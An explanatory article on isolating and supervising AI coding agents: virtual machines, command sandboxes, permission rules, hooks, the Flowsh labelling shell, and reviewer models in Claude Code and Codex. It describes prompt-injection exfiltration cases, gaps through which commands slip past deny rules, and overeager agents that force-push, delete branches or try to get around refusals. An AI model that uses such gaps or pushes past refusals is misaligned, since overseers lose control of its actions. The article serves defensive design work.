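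Claude Code on the web starts each session in a new virtual machine. It normally clones the current branch from GitHub, so the virtual machine doesn't receive unpushed commits or uncommitted edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code can't clone a repository, it can upload a copy of up to 100 megabytes instead. This copy includes uncommitted edits to files that git tracks. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted edits to files with names typical of credentials, but on native Windows it uploads them.

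After Claude pushes its work to a branch, the user can review it, open a pull request or continue the session in a local terminal. A proxy outside the machine holds the user's GitHub credentials. After a period of inactivity, Anthropic takes the machine back. Reopening the session restores the conversation on a fresh machine, but not commands that were still running.

#### Anthropic's three products

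Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, partly based on what each product's users can judge. The containers behind Claude.ai run on Anthropic's own servers, so they mainly protect those servers and keep customers apart. Claude Code asks for approval of actions because most users are developers who can read a shell command. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

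Anthropic has since moved Cowork's harness from the virtual machine to the host, so that it can still respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. Before the move, such a failure made Cowork unusable. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and could break when it was updated. Some of them also needed to work with databases on the host.

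Anthropic believes that moving the harness has minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. But the design no longer ensures that nothing outside the virtual machine can grant an exception, and local MCP servers are now outside the boundary. Cowork is now more like a command sandbox that uses a virtual machine to enforce its limits.

### What isolation costs

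Anthropic rates setting up Claude Code's command sandbox as minimal effort on macOS and low effort on Linux, and setting up a development container as medium effort. Docker Sandboxes come ready-made, but the University of Cambridge notes in its set-up guide that on a Mac they require Apple silicon and macOS 14 or later.

Published figures for start-up time and memory are sparse. Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. These figures don't include the memory that the agent and its tools need, or the time to install a project's dependencies. They also don't apply to Docker Sandboxes, which use virtual machine software that Docker built because Firecracker doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows. Docker describes the start-up as fast but doesn't give a number.

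gVisor's cost depends heavily on what the program does. Anthropic's guide gives these estimates:

| Type of work | Slowdown under gVisor |
|---|---|
| Computation on the processor | About 0% |
| Simple system calls | About 2 times slower |
| Opening and closing many files | Up to 10–200 times slower |

The last row matters for coding agents because installing packages or searching a large project can involve opening thousands of small files. A long calculation would hardly slow down. gVisor can take and release memory as needed, whereas a virtual machine's memory is usually reserved in advance.

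A developer writing in Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) timed the same Docker build of a website on the host and in a Docker sandbox. The build took 1 minute 44.62 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.58 seconds in the sandbox. The developer attributed the difference to normal variation and concluded that the sandbox's microVM added almost no overhead.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only one reported time for each setting. The developer was also using a Mac, where Docker Desktop already runs containers in a virtual machine, so the test probably compared two virtual machines rather than a virtual machine with direct use of the hardware. It also left out the time to create the sandbox, which the developer expects to matter for anyone who starts dozens of sandboxes a minute.

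The same test revealed a compatibility problem. One dependency was built for systems that manage memory in 4-kilobyte blocks, but the sandbox used 16-kilobyte blocks. The build produced all 354 pages and then reported a failure, which took the developer half an hour to trace. An agent could easily waste time trying to fix code that already worked.

Docker sandboxes also use more disk space because they don't share downloaded images, so several agents that need the same database image each store a copy. Anthropic's cloud machines have fixed limits of about 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, according to its *Configure cloud environments*. A large build may exceed these limits.

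For many developers, the larger drawback is losing their existing set-up. A Claude Code cloud session includes what is in the repository, but not the user's personal instructions or MCP servers added only on the user's computer. It also can't complete a browser login to a company's Amazon cloud account. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code locally for work that depends on local tools. Wiesen rejected a virtual machine for Codex for the same reason. Local microVMs give the agent access to the project folder, but they run Linux, so the agent can't fully test an application that needs macOS or Windows.

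Isolation also hides the agent from the company's security team. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack, but this software treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### A command sandbox inside a container

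A container puts the same limits on everything in it, so a user may also want a command sandbox inside it to protect the agent's credentials or the project's git hooks from individual commands. On Linux, this often fails because Bubblewrap has to create new namespaces, which the container's settings may forbid. OpenAI warns that a container can also block the seccomp operations that Codex needs.

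Hardening the container makes it even harder to run a sandbox inside it. Anthropic's example removes all special kernel privileges because a malicious program could use them to gain more power, but an inner sandbox may need some of the same privileges. The user then has to weaken the container, weaken the inner sandbox, or go without the inner sandbox.

OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its command sandbox if the container grants the necessary privileges. Otherwise, OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access and relying on the container for isolation. Codex then stops keeping `.git` and its own settings read-only, and commands can use any files and network connections the container allows.

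Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets its sandbox run inside a container without special privileges, but with less separation between a command and the rest of the container. The outer container then has to provide the main protection, so it should hold only files and credentials that the user is willing to let a command reach.

A virtual machine largely avoids this conflict. An agent can have full rights over the guest's kernel without gaining any over the host's, so there is less reason to forbid it from creating namespaces. Docker Sandboxes use this separation to let an agent run its own containers inside the microVM.

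## Checking commands by rule, before and while they run

A microVM can keep an agent away from the developer's private files, but it doesn't stop the agent from pushing bad code to a shared server over a connection the user has approved. A permission rule can block that push without involving the model in the decision.

### The case for rules

A rule produces the same result for a given command every time, even after a long session or when the agent has read a persuasive web page. The user can also check the result in advance. OpenAI's *Rules* describes `codex execpolicy check`, which shows how a rule file would apply to a given command. Users who write rules can also include examples of commands that each rule should and shouldn't match. Codex tests these when it loads the file, which catches many mistakes before the rule takes effect.

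Rules are also easy to inspect because they are lines of text. A team can keep them in its git repository and review every change. Claude Code lists the rules in force and the settings file each one came from. At OpenAI, Codex's logs record approval decisions, user requests and the results of tool calls. The security team uses these logs to work out why an agent did something that set off an alert.

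Some distinctions are visible only in the wording of a command. OpenAI's internal rules let Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` without asking. These commands inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs containers. `kubectl delete` contacts the same server with the same credentials, so a sandbox that allows the connection also allows the deletion. A Claude Code user can set a rule that makes it ask before running `git push`. According to Anthropic, this rule still applies when Claude Code runs other sandboxed commands without asking.

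An organisation can also impose rules that its members can't remove. Guidance from the University of Vermont recommends such rules for paths that Claude should never touch. Users can't override an administrator's refusal, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read.

### Which rule wins

A Claude Code rule can allow a tool call, ask the user about it or deny it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if another matching rule is more specific. Suppose a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code will still refuse `aws s3 ls`, and the user has to narrow the deny rule to permit it.

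The same order applies across settings files, so a project can't allow what the user has denied. A downloaded project can include its own rules. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent. In an interactive session, it applies the allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

Codex calls the three decisions "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and applies the strictest matching rule. An allow rule grants more in Codex than in Claude Code, because Codex's rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox. A command that matches an allow rule runs there with the developer's full access and no prompt. In Claude Code, if the user has turned the sandbox on, a command that matches an allow rule still starts inside it, but the rule also approves a retry outside.

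### How the harness matches a command

Claude Code compares the text of a command with a pattern in which `*` stands for any text. The rule `git log *` allows only the commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including `git push`. The pattern `ls*` matches `lsof`, a different program, but `ls *` doesn't because of the space before the `*`.

Codex compares a pattern word by word with the start of a command. The pattern `gh`, `pr`, `view` matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub. It doesn't match the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. A pattern can list alternatives for one position, such as `view` or `list`, but it can't contain a wildcard.

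Matching gets harder because one line of shell can start several programs. If a user has allowed `git add`, a harness that looked only at the beginning of a line would also allow whatever came after it. The two products handle this differently:

| Command | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `git add . && npm test` | Splits the line and requires approval for each part that no rule covers | Splits the line and applies the strictest decision to the whole |
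| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Ignores this variable, which is on a list of safe ones, and matches `npm test` | Treats the line as a single bash command |
| `ls *.ts` | Runs it without a prompt, because `ls` has no option that changes files | Treats the line as a single bash command |
| `npm test > log.txt` | Matches `npm test`, then checks `log.txt` against the rules for editing files | Treats the line as a single bash command |

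A variable in front of a command can change which program runs, so Claude Code doesn't apply an allow rule to a command that follows an unfamiliar variable. It still applies deny and ask rules. Wildcards are risky because the shell replaces `*` with the names of matching files before the program starts, and a file's name could look like an option such as `-delete`. By default, Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` without asking but asks about wildcards in commands such as `find`, which can delete files.

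Claude Code also checks nested commands, so a rule that requires a prompt for `git clean` applies even if the command is inside a loop. It prompts the user before running any command that it can't parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Otherwise it applies the rules to one invocation of bash, with the whole script as an argument. OpenAI calls this conservative, and for allow rules it is, since a rule that allows `npm test` no longer matches. But a rule that forbids `git push` doesn't match either, because the first word of the invocation is `bash`, so only the sandbox and the approval policy can stop the push.

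### Codex's approval policies

Rules cover only the commands that someone anticipated, so Codex also has an approval policy, which determines what happens when an action needs permission and no rule has decided whether to allow it. Besides `on-request`, which asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, and `never`, Codex offers a granular policy. The user chooses which kinds of request produce a prompt, and Codex automatically rejects the others. The kinds include sandbox escalations, prompts required by rules and requests from MCP servers.

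Until August 2026, Codex also had an approval policy called `untrusted`, under which it ran commands from a built-in list of safe read operations and asked about the rest. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, reports that OpenAI removed both the policy and the list. A session whose settings still name the policy now stops with an error. In a project the user has marked as untrusted, Codex asks about every command unless a rule allows it.

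The change makes developers rely more on the sandbox. With `untrusted`, a developer could let Codex edit the workspace and still see a prompt before any command that might change something. Crosley finds no direct replacement for this combination. Switching to `on-request` in a writable workspace removes the prompts for commands inside the sandbox. OpenAI refers users to rules if they want prompts for particular commands.

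Combining `on-request` with full access is riskier than it sounds, because the agent usually asks for approval to leave the sandbox or use the network, and full access already allows both. Rules that require a prompt still trigger one, as do some requests from MCP servers. OpenAI lets the user have a reviewer model answer these remaining prompts for them.

### What a hook receives and returns

A pattern can't check which git branch is active or whether the tests have passed. A hook can, because it is an ordinary program. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains how Codex uses one before a tool call. Suppose a team wants to block pushes from its release branch:

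1. The model requests `git push`. Before running the command, Codex starts the hook and sends it a JSON object that contains the tool's name, the command, the working directory and the session's identifier.
2. The hook reads the command and asks git which branch is active.
3. If it is the release branch, the hook returns the decision `deny` with a reason. It can also exit with code 2 and write the reason to its error stream.
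4. Codex blocks the call. If the hook had exited normally without output, Codex would have continued.

A hook can also replace the command with a different one. Another type of hook runs only when Codex is about to show an approval prompt, and can answer it for the user. If several of these hooks run, a single refusal blocks the request.

Codex's hooks had serious gaps in May 2026. Codex passed only simple shell calls to them, because it didn't fully intercept a newer way of running commands. OpenAI therefore described the hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". A faulty hook could also let a command through. If it returned `ask`, which Codex didn't yet support, Codex reported an error and ran the command anyway.

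Claude Code runs hooks before it checks its permission rules. A hook can block a call that an allow rule covers, and according to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, the block holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts. A user can therefore allow all shell commands and rely on a hook to reject a few. A hook that returns `allow`, however, doesn't override deny or ask rules, as Anthropic explains.

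Deny rules do not always take precedence. Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, some of which return their own decision on a call after the hooks have run. Anthropic warns that on a machine without an administrator's settings or a business login, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

### What the text of a command leaves out

Rules and hooks both decide before the command runs, based on little more than its text, so they can miss other programs it calls. Anthropic's documentation gives an example. Docker often fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a user can list `docker *` as a command to run outside it. If the agent runs a build script that calls Docker, the pattern doesn't match, because "docker" doesn't appear in the command. Claude Code keeps the script in the sandbox, and the worst likely result is a failed build.

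The same gap is more serious in a deny rule. A rule denying `docker *` also misses the script, which then runs unless another control stops it. Anthropic says such a rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about a command's arguments are also fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit downloads to GitHub may list an `http://` address and miss the same address with `https://`. Anthropic recommends enforcing such limits through the sandbox.

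An allow rule can be too broad for a similar reason. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, so the rule `python *` allows both a script that adds two numbers and one that deletes the home directory. The script can open files, contact servers and start other programs, including programs the user's deny rules would have blocked. The agent can also write the script just before running it. Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover its own file tools and recognised shell commands, but not files that a Python script opens.

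In Codex, an allow rule for `python3` would let the agent run any Python code outside the sandbox. Programs that run other programs create the same problem. For example, devbox is a tool that sets up development environments, and the rule `devbox run *` matches any command after `run`, including one that deletes the whole directory. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each command they want to allow, such as `devbox run npm test`.

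Users are more likely to save broad rules when saving them is easy. Claude Code offers to save a rule when the user approves a command, and Codex may suggest one during an escalation, so a user tired of prompts can remove many of them with one keystroke. Claude Code limits this risk by saving separate rules for the parts of a chained command and by offering to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

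### Watching what a command does

The alternative is to let the command run and check its effects before they reach anything important. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell for AI agents that works this way. The shell is a research prototype developed at Microsoft that runs on Linux.

Flowsh uses information-flow control, which labels data and carries those labels over to anything derived from it. Each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The label also records who may read the data, either everyone or a list of people.

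When a command combines data from several sources, Flowsh joins their labels, so the result has every source's restrictions. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read something made from both.

#### How Flowsh observes a command

Flowsh starts each command in a new bubblewrap sandbox. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, doesn't inherit environment variables and hides sockets such as Docker's. The command can therefore exchange data with the rest of the computer only through channels that Flowsh monitors.

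The file monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. Whenever a process in the sandbox opens a file for reading, the monitor records the file's inode, the file system's internal entry for it. The inode is the same whichever path the program uses to reach the file. The records go into a buffer, and Flowsh pauses the command when the buffer is three-quarters full. If a record is still lost, Flowsh assumes that the command could have read any file.

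All network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which identifies each server before the command receives data from it. Flowsh then computes the label of a command c:

ℓ(c) = ℓ(agent's context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

The symbol ⊔ means "join the labels". The agent's context is everything the model has read so far, so an agent that has read an untrusted web page passes the page's label on to its next command. The separate term for arguments covers text that the harness inserts into a command without showing it to the main model.

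Flowsh gives the final label to the command's output and to every file it changed. It stores file labels in extended attributes, which are metadata attached to a file, and the sandboxed command can't alter these labels. If an agent saves an untrusted web page today and another session reads the file next week, the second session inherits the label. Tether and ActPlane, two similar systems from 2026, also monitor commands as they run. According to Kim and colleagues, neither system's paper explains how file labels survive a restart of the monitor or how a user can approve an exception.

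#### What Flowsh blocks

Kim and colleagues tested a policy that lets a command write to protected files, or outside the working and temporary directories, only if the command's label is trusted. The command may send a network request only if its label is trusted or the data is public. More detailed policies can name the people or servers allowed to receive particular data.

Flowsh can undo file changes, so it checks them after the command finishes. Until then, it keeps them in OverlayFS, a temporary layer over the real files. If the policy permits all the changes, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject them together, because applying only some could leave the project in an inconsistent state. Flowsh can't undo a network request, so its proxy checks each one before sending it. If a request is forbidden, the proxy refuses it and gives the agent an approval identifier,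 which the agent can use to ask the user to allow the connection in a later command.

The malicious `npm test` from the earlier example reads `~/.aws/credentials` and adds a line to `~/.zshrc`. Suppose it now also tries to send the keys to a server. A rule that allows `npm test` allows all of this. In the tested configuration, Flowsh treats a file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user, so once the test opens the credentials, the proxy refuses to send anything to the server. After the test ends, Flowsh prompts the user about the line in `~/.zshrc`. If the user rejects it, Flowsh also discards the legitimate build file that the test wrote.

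The protection depends on the labels. Kim and colleagues labelled data from package repositories as trusted so that installing a package wouldn't trigger constant approval requests. If the malicious code read only trusted data, this policy would let it change `~/.zshrc` without asking.

Because it exempts trusted data, the policy also doesn't guard against overeager agents. If nothing untrusted has influenced an agent, the policy allows it to send a confidential file to any server. None of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log was a prompt injection, so this policy might have stopped few of them. Removing the exemption for network requests would catch more of these leaks, but Kim and colleagues expect it to produce more approval requests.

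Text rules are also useful alongside Flowsh because Flowsh checks which server a request goes to and what data may have influenced it, but not what the request would make the server do. Its policy therefore treats downloading code from a git server and overwriting the server's shared history the same way, whereas a text rule for `git push` covers only the second.

### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark with 89 command-line tasks. The other contained 17 office and programming tasks that they wrote themselves, such as planning a week or fixing a reported bug, with simulated email, calendar and GitHub services. From these they made 19 attacks, in which an email, web page or other source contained malicious instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol did every task three times with each defence.

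The attacks were harsher than ordinary prompt injections because the experimenters gave the attacker full control of GPT-6.2 Sol's output as soon as malicious text reached the model. The results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists such text.

They compared Flowsh with four defences. The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one imitated Claude Code's file protections and its cloud list of approved websites. The strict one made all files read-only and permitted connections only to package repositories. The last defence tracked labels in the harness but not inside the shell, so it had to treat all shell output as untrusted and confidential. In one set of runs, an ideal approver rejected every action influenced by an attack and accepted everything else. In the other, nobody could approve anything. The results for the 17 tasks were:

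| Defence | Tasks completed, with approver | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels in the harness only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

On Terminal-Bench with an approver, the agent completed 67.8% of runs under Flowsh, with 0.4 approval requests per completed task, and 77.5% under the lax sandbox, with 9.7. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the approver hadn't already clicked through a series of harmless ones.

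The reduction in requests looks larger than most developers would see. With an approver, the lax and standard sandboxes asked for approval before every shell command, even one that only read a file, because neither could guarantee that the command was safe. Codex doesn't do this by default, and neither does Claude Code when its sandbox is on and set to approve commands automatically, so developers who use these settings already get fewer requests.

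The runs without an approver are a closer comparison with those products. In those runs, Flowsh blocked the 3 attacks out of 39 that the standard sandbox let through, but it completed 58.8% of the 17 tasks, while the standard sandbox completed 76.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the gap in completion rates was only 3 percentage points.

### What tracking costs

Most of the wrongly blocked work involved both untrusted and confidential data. Without an approver, the agent completed every run that used only trusted data and every run that combined untrusted data with public data. When a task needed both untrusted and confidential data, the agent completed 6 of 27 runs without an approver and 21 of 27 with one. Such tasks include comparing published papers with a private project and fixing a bug in private code from a stranger's report.

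Some of these blocks were unnecessary, because Flowsh doesn't examine how a program uses what it reads. It counts a file as read even if the program only opened it. It also ignores the order of reads and writes when it labels files, so if a command writes a public summary and then opens a confidential file, Flowsh labels the summary confidential. Tracking data inside each program would be more precise, but it would need separate tools for each programming language and could slow the programs down.

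Flowsh also ends every process when the command that started it finishes. This caused 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, because the agent needed a server or virtual machine to keep running in the background. Web developers would run into this problem quickly, since they often keep a local server running. The proxy also can't handle UDP, a network protocol that newer web connections and many address lookups use.

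Each shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds under Flowsh and 61 to 78 under the lax sandbox. Much of the extra time went to identifying the files a command had read and looking up their labels. Whole tasks took 17 to 34% longer and used 17 to 55% more tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest preparing each sandbox in advance to save some of this time.

Someone also has to choose the labels. For the 17 tasks, Kim and colleagues labelled the files to suit each task, for example by making a draft paper readable only by the research group, and a separate program labelled the data from email and GitHub. For Terminal-Bench they marked all the task files as trusted and public, which partly explains why Flowsh asked so rarely. A company would have to label its own repositories and servers. Flowsh gives each server a single label, so all of GitHub is either trusted or untrusted, although it hosts both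 the company's own code and bug reports from strangers.

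## Letting a second model approve or refuse actions

Permission rules and Flowsh's labels apply the same policy whatever the user has asked for. A reviewer model reads the user's messages before it decides, so it can allow a forced git push only if the user asked for one.

### The case for a reviewer model

Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge "the real-world impact of an action", not only the command's wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess what the script does. The reviewer should also treat several commands joined with `&&` as one action.

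The reviewer then compares the action with what the user has authorised. Under Anthropic's instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question and not an order, and anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users can also add restrictions in their messages. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would normally allow until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. Claude can't lift it by deciding that the user's conditions have been met.

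According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because optimising the main agent to finish the task creates pressure to treat an approval as "just another obstacle to overcome". The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately.

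Frequent approval prompts also lead people to weaken their protection. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One settings file let the agent start another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. In Anthropic's tests, people got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, while the company's reviewer model was as reliable late in the session as at the start.

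### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic calls the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode a classifier. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run without review. Claude Code suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as `python *`, until the user leaves auto mode.
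2. If no rule decides, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the workspace, which the user can check through version control. Writes to protected paths go to the reviewer, even if an allow rule matches.
3. Everything else also goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests. In the first stage, the reviewer answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
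4. If the first stage blocks the action, the reviewer reads the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. The second answer replaces the first.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude gets a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
6. After an action has run, a separate scan checks the result for prompt injections before Claude reads it. If something looks suspicious, the scan adds a warning that tells Claude to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. Claude still receives the content itself.

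Reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, so the first stage quickly clears most actions. It also stops a fair number of harmless ones, most of which the second stage releases. The second stage also releases a few dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, so reducing interruptions makes the system somewhat less safe.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but not the session total. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Anthropic included these limits in case a hijacked or overeager agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Below the limits, a mistaken refusal usually leads to only one retry, because Claude can often find another way to do the work.

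Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, so in the March 2026 design, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit on refusals. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This keeps a few mistaken refusals from ending a long job, but it also gives an agent more attempts to get around the refusals.

Claude can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, Claude's instructions look like the user's, so everything the subagent does could seem authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the delegated task before Claude hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user said. The reviewer also checks each of the subagent's actions, then the subagent's whole history when it finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked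 it. If the last check finds a problem, Claude gets the results with a warning attached.

### What auto mode's reviewer can't see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, the results of tool calls, or calls that only look something up.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example through a false claim that the user has already implicitly approved something. It removes the results because prompt injections usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's example, a file contains instructions to send out the project's `.env` file. The reviewer never sees those instructions, but it can refuse the action without them because the user didn't ask the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

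Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. It was worse at catching overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and tool results, perhaps because the longer transcript included more of the agent's own account of events. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The missing results make some harmless actions look suspicious. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. The reviewer also blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes the directory that `$VAR` refers to, if the variable's value appeared only in earlier output. Claude can then write out the full path and try again.

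Claude Code fills some of these gaps itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and tells the reviewer whether any exists. A user's hook can also add a note about a tool's result.

The reviewer reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude loads at the start of a session. According to Anthropic, a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the reviewer. But a downloaded project can include its own CLAUDE.md, so text the user didn't write can reach the reviewer. Claude Code doesn't, however, read the reviewer's settings from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could use them to add its own exceptions.

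### "Clean up old branches" under auto mode's criteria

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks out some that match a pattern and tries to delete them. Listing them only reads information, so Claude Code would normally allow it without review. The deletion might be `git push origin --delete old-login`. Unless a permission rule covers this command, it goes to the reviewer, which applies four levels of criteria described by Anthropic:

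1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data to outside destinations, so it doesn't apply here.
2. Soft denials block an action unless an exception or the user's request overrides them. One covers deleting something that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name, which fits this case.
3. Exceptions can override soft denials. By default, Claude may push to any branch of the current repository, and git deletes a branch on a server by means of a push. But this exception doesn't cover a push that the list of blocked actions forbids.
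4. Explicit user intent can override a remaining soft denial, but only if the user directly and specifically described the action. "Clean up old branches" doesn't name any branches or say whether to delete them from the server.

The reviewer should therefore block the deletion. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude could then show the user the list and ask. If the user replied "delete old-login from the server", that would override the soft denial because it names the exact action.

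The last level is the hardest to apply. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push.

The result can also depend on the version of Claude Code. Anthropic used to block all direct pushes to a repository's main branch and now allows them by default. Over the same period it added other blocks, including one on deleting or disabling tests that check security features.

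### How Codex Auto-review works

In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second model answers most of the approval prompts that would otherwise go to the user. (Cursor has a different mode with the same name.) OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's version as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The agent's sandbox keeps the same file and network limits.

Commands that can run inside the sandbox run without review, so most reviews concern escalations, such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request or an edit outside the writable directories. The reviewer also handles calls to MCP servers that require approval and visits to new websites in the agent's browser.

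Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer is also a Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. If it needs more information, it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

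The reviewer's decision depends on how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions without specific authorisation, and high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. It should block an agent from searching for credentials, sending private data to an untrusted destination, seriously weakening security settings or risking irreversible damage.

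After a refusal, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent has to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can enter `/approve` and select the action, which permits one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

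An escalated action needs approval to run, so an error or timeout in the review leaves it blocked. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Claude Code also denies an action if its reviewer returns no usable answer.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Most shell commands and network requests, unless a rule or built-in exemption applies | Escalations and other actions that need approval |
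| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls and CLAUDE.md | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Sandbox beneath | Only if the user turns it on | Yes |
| Refusal limits | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user, if one is present | Codex ends the turn |

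An ordinary `npm test` runs in Codex's sandbox without review. In Claude Code, it goes to the reviewer unless a user's rule allows it. If the sandbox is off, the reviewer's approval is the last check before the tests run. A mistake by Codex's reviewer can be just as damaging, because the approved action runs outside the sandbox's limits, but far fewer actions depend on its approval.

Auto mode's reviewer can stop harmful commands that stay inside the workspace. By default, it blocks `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work, unless the user asked for it. Auto-review wouldn't catch a script that deleted uncommitted files in the workspace, because the sandbox allows the deletion.

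Codex's reviewer, unlike auto mode's, can read earlier tool results. It could find there that "job abc123" belongs to the user, but it could also read text an attacker wrote to influence the reviewer.

Under Codex's defaults, deleting old branches would require an escalation, because deleting them on the server needs network access and deleting them on the user's computer needs write access to `.git`. The reviewer could read the list of branches, but it would still have to work out which ones the user meant.

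### Current reviewers and defaults

Auto mode launched in March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its reviewer. Anthropic's later documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer, with a few exceptions, regardless of which model the main agent uses. Anthropic can also change the reviewer remotely.

Anthropic also offers a version of the review that runs on its own servers. According to Anthropic's October 2026 release notes, users can choose the model for the review that Claude Code manages itself, but not for the server's review. Since November, if a user has turned off telemetry and the server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or denies the action. It falls back on the older reviewer only if the user has chosen to keep it.

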